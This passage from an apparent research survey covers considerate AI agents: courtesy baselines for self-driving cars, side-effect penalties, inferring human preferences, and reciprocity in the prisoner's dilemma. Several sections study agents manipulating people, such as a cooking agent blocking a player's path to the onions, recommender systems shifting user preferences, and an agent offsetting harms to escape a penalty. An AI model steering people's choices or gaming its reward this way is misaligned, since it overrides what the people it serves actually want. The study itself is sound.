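One simulation compared three baselines for judging harm to a human driver who wants to turn right while a self-driving car comes from the driver's left, going straight on. The driver could turn at once if the car were absent or fully helpful, but would have to slow down if it carried on. The courteous car went first when the baseline was the car carrying on, but braked and let the driver go under either of the other two.

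For example, suppose the driver loses 4 seconds if the car goes first, and the car loses 3 seconds if it yields.

| Baseline | Driver's delay in the baseline | Penalty if the car goes first | The car yields if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 | 4λ | λ > 3/4 |
| Robot fully helpful | 0 | 4λ | λ > 3/4 |
| Robot carrying on | 4 | 0 | never |

With the carrying-on baseline, the designer can set λ to a million and the car will still go first.

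If the baseline is a fully helpful car, the cut-off never applies, because no plan can leave the driver better off than that car would. The car then chooses exactly as if it counted the driver's whole cost, an objective that Sun and colleagues had rejected as too timid. The robot-absent baseline has nearly the same effect, since a car's presence rarely makes driving easier for others. Only the carrying-on baseline reliably avoids the timidity, and it does so by treating whatever the car is already doing as acceptable.

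None of the three baselines accounts for right of way. At a junction where the vehicle on the right has priority, the human driver in this simulation should go first, but the carrying-on baseline lets the car take that priority. If the car is on a main road, the driver should wait, but the other two baselines make the car yield anyway. A baseline that gave the driver whatever the traffic rules allow would avoid both mistakes, but someone would have to write the rules into it.

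Sun and colleagues call the robot-absent baseline very generous. They also doubt that the fully helpful baseline is fair, because the car may be carrying a passenger whose needs count too. Passengers may be less demanding than this suggests. Krügel and Uhl (2024) found in a representative German survey, reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

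### Courtesy in simulation and in recorded traffic

In most of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the choice of baseline made no difference because the driver would have kept a steady speed under all three. The simulated road was one-tenth scale, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. When both vehicles were travelling at 0.85 metres per second, a selfish car changed lanes just in front of the driver, who had to brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to slow down. At 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed and merged behind the driver instead. In a left-turn simulation, the selfish car turned across the driver's path, forcing the driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

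In another scenario, an obstacle blocked the self-driving car's lane while a human driver approached from the other direction and another vehicle waited behind the car. With the fully helpful baseline and a high courtesy weight λ, the car reversed to stop the vehicle behind from pulling out, let the human driver through, and then went round the obstacle. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on real roads. The car was designed to be courteous only to the oncoming driver, so it gave no weight to the delay it caused the vehicle behind.

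*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models congestion at a bottleneck. It weighs each vehicle's own delay against the extra delay that one more vehicle adds to the whole system. This is close to a robot-absent baseline applied to all drivers together.

To find out whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues used NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle movements filmed from buildings beside American highways. They took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that best explain observed behaviour. They fitted one purely selfish cost function and one with the courtesy term added. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the courteous version produced paths closer to the ones people had driven and left more room for the driver behind.

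This is weaker evidence of courtesy than it looks. A driver who leaves room may be trying to avoid being hit from behind, a motive the selfish cost function may not have modeled well. Adding the courtesy term also cut the estimated weight on speed to about a hundredth and raised the weight on smooth acceleration more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the recordings aren't enough to separate the motives. If all three baselines are the same for lane changes, lane changes also can't show which one people have in mind.

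Even if designers could estimate perfectly from the recordings how courteous people are, they would still have to decide how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues point out that people may not be the right model, and suggest that a car could be more courteous than a human driver, particularly when it has no passengers.

### Comparing with the start or with doing nothing

Baselines matter off the road as well. Among the rewards that Alamdari and colleagues propose is one for avoiding negative change, which compares the state s′ in which the agent leaves the world with the state s₀ in which it found it:

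F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

As before, each V is a possible value function and P(V) is its probability. The agent loses reward if it lowers a person's prospects but gains nothing by raising them above where they started, because the minimum stays at the old value. With this version, the agent left the doll where it was.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that, under this reward, the agent can do harm and then do just enough good to cancel it. Suppose Alice's prospects in the kitchen are worth 20 points. The robot chef uses up her milk, which lowers her total by 5, and leaves her a portion of dinner, which raises it by 5. Her total is still 20, so the robot receives no penalty, even if Alice would never have agreed to the swap. If a single value function adds up several people's prospects, the robot can even take from Alice and compensate Bob. Giving each person a separate value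 function prevents this, because the minimum stops Bob's gain from counting, but the robot can still offset a harm to Alice with a benefit to her.

Earlier work on side effects had a different problem with baselines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks later, which gives it a reason not to break a vase while crossing a room. But the reward also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating it, because the agent can't use the food once it has been eaten. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the agent's abilities with what they would have been if it had done nothing, and prove that this works in environments without chance events. Attainable utility preservation, a related method by Turner and colleagues, penalizes actions that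 change the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which may be chosen at random. Alamdari and colleagues note that both methods measure what the agent itself can do, whereas their own method is based on other people's prospects.

When an agent's actions are compared with doing nothing, it also matters when the inaction is supposed to begin. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Compared with never having opened the door, leaving it open breaks the vase, so the agent has a reason to close it. But if the comparison restarts at each step, then once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the agent leaves without closing the door.

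Sun and colleagues' baseline, in which the car carries on as it was, resets in this way every tenth of a second. Once the car has begun accelerating into a gap, carrying on means accelerating, so a driver who has to brake for it may no longer count as inconvenienced. A baseline fixed at the start of the manoeuvre would avoid this, but the car would then have to determine when a manoeuvre starts.

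### Estimating how considerate other drivers are

A car can also estimate how considerate other drivers are. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) infers each driver's SVO from the way the driver moves, using the weighted-sum version of SVO, which has no baseline. The car predicts how a driver would behave at each of a range of SVO angles and keeps the angle whose prediction best matches what the driver is doing. It uses this estimate to predict the driver's next moves and to plan its own.

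Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges from NGSIM recordings of another highway, US 101. A model in which selfish drivers react to one another had 5 percent less prediction error than a program that treated other vehicles as moving obstacles. The error was 18 percent lower than that program's when the model gave each driver the best-fitting fixed angle, and 25 percent lower when it updated the angle during the merge. Merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than the drivers around them.

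In one merge, a driver first refused to make room, then dropped back, and closed the gap once the other vehicle was in. The driver's estimated social value orientation (SVO) angle went from selfish to more prosocial and back within seconds. In psychology, SVO is meant to describe a person's general preferences. An angle that changes this fast may improve predictions but be weak evidence of how much the driver cares, since it could also reflect when the driver noticed the other vehicle.

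A car that can estimate how considerate other drivers are isn't necessarily considerate itself. In Schwarting and colleagues' left-turn simulation, the car waited for two selfish drivers to pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down for it. A selfish car could use the same estimate to pick out people it can safely cut off. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers might give the car a prosocial orientation of its own, but also that it could become more competitive while merging.

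*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that such models assume too much about what drivers can know about one another. A driver usually can't tell where another vehicle is going, so concern for the other driver can realistically cover only safety and comfort, which are easier to infer. The courtesy term has the same weakness, because the car can't tell how much a delay harms somebody without knowing, for instance, whether that person is late for a train.

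### Tests with human drivers

Recorded drivers can't react to a new car, so a planner that looks courteous beside them may still annoy or confuse real people. Recordings are nevertheless a common test. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024), for example, demonstrates its planner on recorded traffic from the NGSIM dataset. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) found that researchers mostly evaluate similar planners in simulations without human drivers. Studies with human drivers tend to be small, and one of the most thorough they found had 24 participants, who each met the car only three times.

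Scarì and colleagues ran a driving simulator test in which people encountered a vehicle controlled by a widely used planner while merging onto a highway. They measured whether the merge succeeded, as well as perceived safety, workload and participants' opinions of the other vehicle, and compared the results with merges between two human drivers. They argue that these measures reveal differences in the driver's experience that the usual technical ones don't capture. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) provides a simulator in which live drivers can interact with vehicles controlled by any planner, because experiments with real vehicles are often expensive, risky and hard to scale.

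Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed a larger experiment in which fifty licensed drivers met self-driving cars at a four-way junction in a virtual-reality simulator. One type of car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. Each car matched the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. The table shows how often the human driver went first, totalled across three junction layouts.

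| Type of car | When the car had right of way | When the driver had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

None of these cars used a courtesy term, but the always-yielding one shows roughly what a very generous baseline would do. Right of way made a difference of 24 percentage points to who went first with the human-like car, but only 9 with the always-yielding car. When a car gives way to everyone, right of way largely stops determining who waits, even if no driver intends to take advantage of the car.

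### Does courtesy invite others to push in?

If people learn that a car will always give way, they may stop giving way to it. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) illustrates the incentive with a pedestrian who gains 1 point by walking, loses 1 by waiting and loses 1,000 in a crash. The pedestrian is better off stepping out only if the chance that the car will stop is above 99.8 percent. Few human drivers are that reliable, but a self-driving car might be.

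In a test of this, 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy virtual street for points and a small payment. They knew that self-driving cars would always stop for them and that human drivers might not. The estimated probability of stepping out into a short gap in the traffic was 73 percent if the next vehicle was self-driving and 26 percent if a person was driving it. By the usual psychological measure, 32 of the 36 participants were prosocial, so people don't have to be unusually selfish to behave this way.

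Participants could also signal to human drivers, who stopped for them half the time. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at trials where the risk of a crash was similar for both kinds of vehicle, the difference disappeared: 71 percent crossed in front of self-driving cars and 72 percent in front of human drivers. This comparison left out more than a third of the trials, so it is less reliable than the first, but it suggests that people were responding to how safe it was to cross and had no particular wish to bully machines.

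That makes the experiment better evidence about collision avoidance than about courtesy, since a wholly selfish car would also stop for a pedestrian to avoid the damage of a collision. Courtesy also covers cases where nobody is in danger and the only question is who loses a few seconds, and in those cases the choice of baseline matters. Under the robot-absent baseline, someone who pushes in would have had a clear road, so the car has a reason to make way for them, as it would for a patient driver. But under the carrying-on baseline, that person would have had to wait anyway, so the car has no reason beyond safety to make way.

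Courtesy may also benefit the car. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies. Vehicles that made room for others could benefit too, especially in heavy traffic. But the simulated vehicles follow fixed rules, so they can't learn to take advantage of one another.

Policing can discourage pushing in without making the cars less courteous. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the estimated probability of stepping out fell from 38 percent when participants were alone to 16 percent when a police officer stood nearby, even though the officer stopped offenders only half the time.

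## How can an agent find out what its partner wants?

The caring coefficient λ multiplies the agent's estimate of its partner's payoff, so when that estimate is wrong, caring more can make the agent do more harm. Suppose the robot chef wrongly believes that students hate finding leftovers in the fridge. With a low λ, it throws leftovers away only when it needs the shelf, but with a high λ, it interrupts making dinner to throw out all the leftovers the students were planning to eat.

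Most of the agents described so far were given information about what their partners wanted. Sun and colleagues gave their car the driver's cost function, and Alamdari and colleagues gave their agent a list of value functions with a probability for each. An agent that meets a stranger can learn only from that person's behaviour, and perhaps from records of how other people behaved.

### Learning from records of human play

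In chess, an agent needs no model of human players, because it can prepare for the best reply and gains if its opponent makes a mistake. In a common-interest game, a partner's mistake also hurts the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an option with a reward of 8 if the partner responds well and 1 if the partner responds badly. An agent that expects perfect partners will choose this option, but with an ordinary person it may get only 1.

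They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. In each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to fit a model that predicts a person's next move, and the other half to fit a second model, which stood in for an unfamiliar person during tests. One agent practised with the first model. Others practised only with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a small population of other agents.

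The agents that had never encountered human play did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but they struggled to match even an agent that only copied human moves when paired with the stand-in for a human. The agent that had practised with the model of human play did much better with the stand-in.

Then 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). But Carroll and colleagues had first removed 41 games because the participants barely tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant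 (p = .06).

The gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents expected everyone to go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The team's shared score then reflects an adjustment that only the human made. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. It kept to the short route when fetching soup, but let the person choose the direction when carrying onions.

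This method assumes that future partners will play like the people in the recordings. It also predicts only what people do, which may not be what they want. The agent still aims only for the score. In early attempts, agents that practised with a competent human model from the start often never learned to cook and left the model to earn all the points. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the human model.

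It is also unclear how much the human recordings contribute. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that just any sufficiently unpredictable partner would have helped as much. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later tested agents that had practised only with large pools of artificial partners. Several of these agents scored around 160 when paired with the same human models in the ring-shaped kitchen. The best published scores until then were 93 from one starting position and 107 from the other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a variety of conventions, which are different workable ways of sharing out the same job. In a study with 25 people in that kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. Variety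 among practice partners may therefore matter more for a high score than whether they are modelled on people.

### When people want something other than the score

However varied such a pool is, its partners usually all want a high score, but a person may not. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen where a soup can contain three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are further away. Onion soup earns points faster, so all the partners in an ordinary pool learn to make it. If a person then fetches tomatoes because they dislike onions, an agent trained with this pool may add an onion to their pot, making a mixed soup that is worth no points.

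Their method, hidden-utility self-play, prepares the agent for partners with unusual preferences:

1. List the events that a person might care about, such as picking up a tomato, putting a plate on the counter or delivering a soup.
2. Give each event a random weight, positive or negative. The weighted sum of events is a hidden reward.
3. Train an artificial partner to maximise this hidden reward, alongside an agent that maximises the task score and can't see the hidden reward.
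4. Repeat this with many sets of weights, and keep the partners whose behaviour differs most.
5. Make up half of the pool from these partners and half from partners who want a high score.
6. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. It has to work out from their moves what kind of partner it has.

The method made little difference with Carroll and colleagues' human models, which only make onion soup, but a large difference with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. With that partner, the new agent averaged 278 points, while agents trained in the usual ways averaged between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also ran a study with 60 volunteers. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent added a wrong ingredient to a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times per game on average, compared with about 0.4 times for the others. It correctly added tomatoes 1.41 times per game,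 which the others never did. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, about the same as the other agents, which scored between 325 and 344.

The designer has to think of the right events in advance. If a person wants to avoid being hurried, and no event on the list captures hurry, the pool won't contain anyone like them. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best response, but a reward that is always zero already does this, because it makes every way of playing a best response. The same behaviour is compatible with many different wants, so no amount of watching can fully show which ones a person has.

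The final agent isn't considerate in this report's sense either, because its reward is still the task score. It helps the tomato lover because mixed soup earns nothing. If it could earn more by filling every pot with onions before the person got there, its training would favour doing so. A designer could change this by adding λ times the partner's hidden reward to the agent's objective, which is possible because the hidden weights are known during training. But it is hard to decide how much one unit of hidden reward is worth.

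### Payoffs without a common scale

Doubling all the weights in a partner's hidden reward doesn't change the partner's behavior, because the same choices are still best. But in a weighted sum of the agent's and partner's payoffs, doubling the partner's payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, the weight on them.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, the partner's possible payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5. An agent with λ = 0.5 that faces a cooperator scores 4.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects. If someone writes the partner's payoffs as 0, 2, 6 and 10 instead, the agent scores 6 by cooperating and still 5 by defecting, so it cooperates. The partner's preferences are the same in both cases, so the partner's behaviour can't show which set of numbers is right.

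The other objectives are even more sensitive than a weighted sum to changes in the partner's payoffs. If all the partner's payoffs rise by 10, a weighted-sum agent makes the same choices as before, but an inequity-averse agent is now far behind its partner, and an agent with a target angle is far from that angle.

Economists call the difficulty of comparing one person's gains and losses with another's the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Designers often handle this by rescaling each party's payoffs so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. This amounts to a moral decision to treat everyone's range of outcomes as equally important. If Alice's worst dinner causes an allergic reaction that sends her to hospital and Bob's is merely bland, rescaling gives the two dinners the same weight. Money is an imperfect common scale because the same sum matters more to a poor person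 than to a rich one.

An agent does not have to compare its own payoff with its partner's if it has no payoff of its own, or if it only compares what the partner gets with what the partner could have gotten.

### Inferring the goal

Assistance games use the first of these approaches. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, the person and the agent receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates them as it watches the person act.

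Uncertainty about what its partner wants gives an agent a reason to wait or ask. Suppose a student is 60 percent likely to want an omelette and 40 percent likely to want pancakes. A robot helping her gains 10 points for starting on the right dish and loses 10 for the wrong one. If it starts on the omelette at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it first waits to see whether she takes out the flour, it loses 1 point for the delay but learns which dish she wants, so it can expect 10 − 1 = 9 points. It should start without waiting only if it is more than 95 percent sure what she wants.

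Most work on assistance games has considered only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building game in Minecraft, where the person can see the house they are supposed to build and the assistant can't. There are around 10^400 possible houses, far too many to consider one at a time. But houses have a regular structure, so the assistant can infer a good deal about the rest from a few walls.

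To infer a person's goal from their actions, an agent needs to know how people with that goal tend to act, so assistance games still need a model of human behaviour. *AssistanceZero* evaluates its assistants with a model fitted to human play, much as Carroll and colleagues did. If a model overestimates how efficiently people act, an agent may mistake a detour for a sign of what the person wants.

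Assistance games also assume that the agent wants nothing for itself or for anyone else, so the person has no reason to mislead it. That changes if the agent represents another party. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller's agent gives weight to her payoff can gain by pretending that a high price would ruin her. And if the agent serves two people at once, it has to compare their payoffs.

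### Leaving options open

Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an agent could help people without working out their goals, by increasing their empowerment. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect which situation they end up in. If chance plays no part, empowerment over a given number of steps is the logarithm of the number of situations the person could bring about in that time. A student who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent, without knowing where she wants to go, unlocks a door that lets her reach eight rooms, her empowerment rises to 3 bits.

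The idea resembles Alamdari and colleagues' supplement for preserving skills, but the designer doesn't have to list the skills or say how likely people are to use them. Du and colleagues found that this approach avoided mistakes that goal inference made when a person's goal was ambiguous or missing from the agent's list. Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments, so a 2024 paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimates it with learned representations and applies the method to Overcooked.

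Empowerment assumes that more options are better and, like the basic version of Alamdari and colleagues' supplement, ignores what each option is worth to the person. It also discourages an agent from finishing tasks. Raw eggs can still become an omelette, pancakes or a cake, so a robot that only maximised the student's empowerment might never cook them. Goal inference handles this case much better, because the robot makes an omelette once it is confident that she wants one. Protecting options is most useful early on, when the agent knows little about the person and could easily do something it can't reverse.

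### Guaranteeing the partner a minimum

Another approach is to look for a strategy that gives the partner a decent result whatever they turn out to want. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider two players who repeat the same game for a fixed number of rounds. Each has a type, which determines their payoffs and which the other player can't see. The agent should minimise its altruistic regret:

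altruistic regret = sum over all rounds of (partner's payoff under the standard − partner's actual payoff)

The standard is the Nash equilibrium of a single round that gives the partner the lowest payoff, excluding any equilibrium that another one improves on for both players. The table shows the standard in three games, leaving out equilibria in which players choose at random. In the first two games, both players get nothing if they make different choices from each other.

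| Game | Equilibria (agent's payoff, partner's payoff) | Standard for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer option A to option B | 2, 2 and 1, 1 | 2 |
| Agent prefers A, partner prefers B | 2, 1 and 1, 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 1 |

Suppose the players in the first game settle on B for ten rounds. The partner gets 10 points instead of the 20 it would have got under the standard, so the agent's altruistic regret is 10. If the players make different choices from each other for three rounds and then settle on A for the other seven, the partner gets 14 and the regret is 6.

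Despite its name, altruistic regret only sets a minimum standard for the partner's payoff, and in some games that minimum is low. In the second game, an agent that always insists on its own favourite has no altruistic regret, because the partner still gets the 1 point that the standard requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard is mutual defection, so an agent can defect in every round against a defector and have no regret. It does have regret if it exploits a cooperator, because the partner then gets 0.

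However, it doesn't require deciding how many of the agent's points equal one of the partner's, because it only compares the partner's payoffs with one another. A milder problem of scale arises when the agent has to do well on average across many partners, since their payoffs must then be compared. Loftin and colleagues put all payoffs between 0 and 1, so a given shortfall counts equally for every partner.

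### Partners who learn and cooperate

No strategy can guarantee a good result with partners who might do anything. Loftin and colleagues assume that the agent's partners come from a socially intelligent population, whose members are consistent and compatible. They are consistent if each does almost as well over the whole game, whatever the other player does, as if they had always played the best single action. They are compatible if, when two of them play each other, both almost certainly do about as well as in one of the equilibria that survive the comparison above.

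Consistency alone isn't enough. Two consistent players can get stuck on option B in the first game because neither gains by switching alone. If the whole population is stuck this way, even unlimited recordings of it contain no example of a better outcome.

Compatibility alone isn't enough either. The members might recognise one another by a sequence of opening moves, like a secret handshake, and spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. An agent would then have to imitate them perfectly in every round, and the number of recordings it would need grows exponentially with the length of the game.

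With both assumptions, imitating the opening is enough. Loftin and colleagues call their strategy imitate-then-commit:

1. Learn from recordings how members of the population play the opening rounds.
2. Play the opening as a member would, and keep count of what both players do.
3. Use these counts to choose a fixed way of playing to which the partner's best response pays, on average, at least as much as the partner earned in the opening.
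4. Play that way until the end.

In the first game, two members would mostly both choose A during the opening. The agent then commits to A permanently. If the partner tries B, it gets nothing, and because it is consistent, it soon returns to A.

The main theorem puts a limit on the agent's average altruistic regret per round. The regret is small if the population is reliably consistent over the whole game and reliably compatible within the opening, and if there are enough recordings. The part of the limit that depends on the recordings is

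N^(2m + 2) × number of types × m² × log K / K

where N is the number of actions, m is the length of the opening and K is the number of recorded games. The length of the whole game doesn't appear in it. For two actions, two types and an opening of five rounds, getting this term below 0.1 takes about 36 million recorded games. That is hardly practical, but applying the same formula to the imitation of a 100-round game gives a number with more than 60 digits. These are worst-case figures, and real people's habits are probably much easier to learn.

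The recordings also have to include each player's type, so somebody must already know what the recorded people wanted. The theorem shows how to use those known preferences to find out a new partner's, but it doesn't cover how the recorded people's preferences became known.

People are also not always consistent. Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish strangers they would never meet again, which lowers their payoff if payoff means money. They might count as consistent if payoff includes the satisfaction of punishing a free rider, but then an agent has to know about that satisfaction too.

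### An assistant that imitates its users' colleagues

Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) also apply this analysis to conversational assistants in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*. They imagine a team leader, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be tactful with her colleagues. The assistant stays curt under pressure and assigns work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

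An assistant trained on conversations between human colleagues could fail like this even if it imitates them well. If it behaves slightly differently from what people expect of a colleague, they treat it differently, for example by withholding information. The conversation then reaches a situation that was rare in the training data because human colleagues rarely provoked it. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitation may be the wrong objective, and propose low altruistic regret towards socially intelligent users instead.

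Their argument rests on the theorem and an invented example, so it doesn't show that an assistant trained this way would do better. But it does identify a gap in the Overcooked models. People may change their behaviour in response to the agent, as Alice's colleagues do when they stop talking, but Carroll and colleagues' human model never does.

### Knowing a partner well enough to steer them

Loftin and colleagues describe the second half of imitate-then-commit as coercive. The agent stops adapting, and the partner has to find the best response to it. In their theorem, this benefits the partner or at least does it little harm. But an agent that can predict how someone will respond can also choose its actions to bring about a particular response.

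In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to influence their human partners in the cooking game Overcooked. The agents learned from recordings of human pairs, without trial and error with people. They then played under new rules that doubled the points for some soups. In one kitchen, the bonus applied to soups the human delivered, and in another, to soups made only of tomatoes. The human players didn't know about the bonuses.

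In the first kitchen, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to the person, who would then drop the onion they were carrying, pick up the plate and serve the soup. Some players in the recordings had put down a plate they didn't need, and others had abandoned what they were doing to pick up a plate nearby. The learning method combined these two behaviors into a strategy that nobody in the recordings had used on purpose.

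According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the agent averaged 220 points in this kitchen, about 50 percent more than the best comparison method. In the kitchen with the tomato bonus, it averaged 165 points, about twice as many as the best comparison method.

For two more kitchens, Hong and colleagues had the agent estimate its partner's current strategy from the partner's recent moves. If the person seemed to be going for onions, the agent stood in the way until they switched to tomatoes, then went back to work. To check that the higher scores came from influence and not from better cooking, the researchers also paired the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the training methods then scored about the same. Only ten people took part in the study. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a robotics researcher who was not involved,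 told Science News that he would have liked better documentation of how the agent changed people's behaviour.

Yu and colleagues' agent and another agent both use a person's moves to work out what that person is trying to cook. Yu and colleagues' agent then helps a person who likes tomatoes make tomato soup, while the other stops people from fetching the onions they were heading for. Both were trained only to raise the team's score. The accuracy of an agent's model of a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the person will benefit from it.

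The participants did earn more points under the new rules, so if they wanted points, the agent helped them. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than the person can coach them, but one that is mistaken about what people value will steer them away from it.

Giving weight to the partner's payoff isn't enough, because an agent may be able to change what its partner wants. Science News mentions earlier research in which recommender systems could learn to shift users' preferences towards ones that were easier to predict and satisfy. An agent that counts its partner's satisfaction has the same incentive. If the robot chef can get the students used to black coffee, it no longer has to leave them any milk, and by its own measure they are just as well off. Judging the outcome by the preferences people had before they met the agent would remove the incentive,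 but would also give the agent no credit for introducing someone to a dish they come to love.

Micah Carroll, who led the Overcooked study described earlier, told Science News that blocking another cook's path could be seen as coercion. He pointed out that people have no way yet to tell a system what kinds of influence they accept. For example, someone might be happy for an agent to argue for a plan but not to force it on them. An agent could still distinguish between the two kitchen tactics by considering how each affects the person's options. Putting a plate on the counter gives the person another option and leaves the onions within reach, while standing in front of the onions takes an option away.

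## How can an agent cooperate without being exploited?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gives its partner's payoff enough weight cooperates whatever the partner does. If it does this every round and the partner always defects, the agent earns 0 points a round while the partner earns 5 and has no reason to start cooperating.

The usual remedy is direct reciprocity, in which two parties meet repeatedly and each bases its choice on what the other did before. Tit for Tat, the program that won Robert Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

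### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

For the first tournament, 14 scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma each submitted a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit for Tat came first with an average of 504 points per match. Axelrod published an analysis of the results and then held a second tournament with 63 programs and matches of unpredictable length, and Tit for Tat won again.

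Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning it never defects first. It retaliates, so a partner gains little by continuing to defect. It forgives a partner who goes back to cooperating. And it is clear, so other players can work out how to get its cooperation.

Tit for Tat copies its partner's last move, so it can never finish a match ahead. It came first in Axelrod's tournament because programs were ranked by total points, and both sides tended to score well in its matches. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) points out that Tit for Tat would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won.

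They also used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and having the group winners play a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, while another program won 30 percent. However, the eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent, so the new analysis weakens the case for Tit for Tat much more than the case for niceness. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of tournament.

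### How likely must another round be?

Reciprocity gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate only if the players are likely enough to meet again. Let w be the probability that each round is followed by another, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

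Suppose first that the partner never forgives, and answers a single defection by defecting for good. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − w) points. If it defects from the start, it gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2.

Tit for Tat is easier to exploit because it forgives. The agent can defect in one round, cooperate in the next to make peace, and then defect again. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which comes to 5/(1 − w²) points on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

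3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²)

This simplifies to 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. At w = 0.6, for example, the agent expects 7.5 points from steady cooperation, 7.8 from alternating and 6.5 from steady defection. It would therefore cooperate with the unforgiving partner but alternate against Tit for Tat.

Many accounts give a simpler rule, that cooperation can be worthwhile if w is greater than c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. This rule holds for the donation game, in which c and b are fixed. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes this game as the most basic model of reciprocity.

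The rule doesn't hold for the payoffs used here, because the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the other player does. Cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 points and gains the other player 3, while cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 and gains the other player 4. The rule could therefore produce a threshold of 2/3 or 1/4. The 2/3 threshold happens to be right for Tit for Tat, but neither is right for the partner who never forgives.

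In a single round of the donation game, c/b is also the threshold for the caring coefficient λ. A selfish agent with a 60 percent chance of meeting a Tit for Tat partner again therefore cooperates in the same donation games as an agent with λ = 0.6 that will never see its partner again. In a known final round, like the robot chef's last day of term, only the caring agent would still cooperate in those games.

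### Recovering from mistakes

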